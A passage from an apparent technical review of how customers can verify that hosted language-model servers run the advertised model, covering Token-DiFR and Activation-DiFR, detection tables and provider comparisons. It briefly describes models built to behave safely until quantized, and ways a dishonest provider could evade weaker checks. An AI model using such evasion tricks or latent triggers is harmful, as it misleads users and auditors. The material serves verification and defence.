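Kaya's half-size rounding error is a measured example of this, and Kadadekar's nine "hidden danger" builds passed a quality check but refused far less often. Safety screens that take less work, such as the refusal-template index and Per-Channel Reduction, cannot replace the test either.

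A safety test at full precision cannot replace a test of the quantized model, because someone can prepare a model to behave well until it is quantized and badly afterwards.

### Checking a server from outside

A customer who sends requests to another company's server cannot inspect its weights or cache. If the model is open, the customer can run a trusted copy and compare outputs, but outputs sometimes differ even between servers that both run the model as claimed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measures how large the differences are and whether ordinary rounding could explain them.

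Their main method, Token-DiFR, works on ordinary text output:

1. The customer sends a prompt with a known random seed, and the provider returns its reply.
2. The customer passes the prompt and reply through the trusted copy in a single prefill, which gives the logits $\ell$ at every position.
3. From the seed, the customer recreates the random number $g_i$ that the sampler added for each candidate token $i$. At temperature $T$, the sampler picks the token with the highest total $\ell_i + T g_i$.
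4. If the trusted copy would have picked token $v$ and the provider returned token $t$, the score for that position is

$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

5. The customer limits extreme scores, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with the range from servers known to be honest.

Suppose the highest total is 5.30 and the next is 5.28. If the provider returned the second token, the score is only 0.02, and rounding could easily have swapped the two. If it returned a token with a total of 3.30, the score is 2.00, which rounding alone rarely produces.

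Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 chat prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. The setups counted as honest included two types of GPU, with models run on one GPU or split across four. With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest servers. Slightly altered configurations often matched on more than 95%, so the method needs many tokens to tell them apart.

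The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The AUC is the chance that a sample from the altered server scores higher than one from an honest server. The "strict" columns count only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest samples. In every column, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Tokens per sample | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict | FP8 cache, AUC | FP8 cache, strict |
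|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper's main claim, that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights, is based on the ordinary AUC. But a customer who wants few false accusations needs about 1,000 tokens to detect 4-bit weights and between 3,000 and 10,000 to detect an FP8 cache. At a few dollars per million tokens, either check costs at most a few cents.

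Simpler statistics are easier to cheat than Token-DiFR. Cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the trusted copy assigns to the provider's tokens, rises when a provider quantizes the model. The provider can bring it back to the expected value by lowering the temperature slightly. A detector based on cross-entropy then does little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model.

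The second method, Activation-DiFR, needs the provider's help. For each token, the provider multiplies the model's activations by an agreed random matrix, which compresses thousands of numbers into a few, and sends the result as a fingerprint. The customer does the same with the trusted copy and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this method needed 2 to 4 tokens to detect 4-bit weights and about 16 to detect an FP8 cache. A provider that served a cheaper model would also have to run the correct one to produce valid fingerprints, which would remove the saving. But the customer cannot tell from the fingerprints whether the provider sampled its reply from the model.

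### Limits of outside checks

Both methods require the model's weights, so customers cannot use them on closed models, but the companies that own those models can use them to check their own servers. Token-DiFR also needs a shared seed and the provider's sampling rule. Testing with greedy decoding (temperature 0) avoids both requirements, but a dishonest provider could serve the correct model only for requests at that temperature. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding.

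The customer also has to decide which differences count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Hugging Face's software, even with BF16 weights and an unrounded cache, diverged from vLLM at least as much as an FP8 cache did. Karvonen and colleagues excluded Hugging Face's software from the honest range because including it would have made real changes harder to detect. Even with that exclusion, the method's standard score could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on that model.

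A detected difference may come from something other than rounding, such as the chat template. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues collected about 500,000 greedy tokens from each of five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's score was close to that of BF16, and SiliconFlow's matched the FP8 format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence.

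Hidden instructions can cause similar false alarms. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the prompt lengths reported by nine hosted services with lengths counted locally. Five services reported extra tokens, which suggests that the provider had added a system prompt. One statistical test for substituted models flagged all five, and another flagged four. Comparing token counts first takes little effort and helps testers avoid mistaking an added prompt for changed weights. An added system prompt also matters for safety because a short instruction can change how often a model refuses.

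### Providers of the same model differ

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes a regular comparison of companies that host the same open model. Each service's score is a percentage of the score of a reference copy that Artificial Analysis runs itself. In the August results, the lowest-scoring services produced only about half as many output tokens as the reference copy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis links lower scores to output limits and reduced reasoning effort, so providers can weaken a model in ways other than quantization.

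*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Accuracy on AIME 2025 ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. The six versions labelled FP8 or "Turbo" scored 9 points lower on average than the 13 labelled BF16. This gap amounts to fewer than three AIME problems, but the same six also scored 5.5 points lower on a larger mathematics test. The labels are only a rough guide to precision, because OpenAI released this model with many of its weights already in 4 bits.

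Services with the same model name also differ in ways unrelated to precision. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found differences in context limits, speed and error handling, but did not test answer quality. These differences can also distort published test results. Epoch AI, in *why benchmarking is hard*, names bugs and instabilities at providers as the biggest source of evaluation errors.

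Even a model's own developer can miss a fault for weeks. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies.

These comparisons measured accuracy, speed or similarity of output, but not refusal. A customer who relies on a hosted model's refusals can run the paired test against a trusted copy. The customer should repeat the test regularly, because a provider can change the configuration without changing the model's name.
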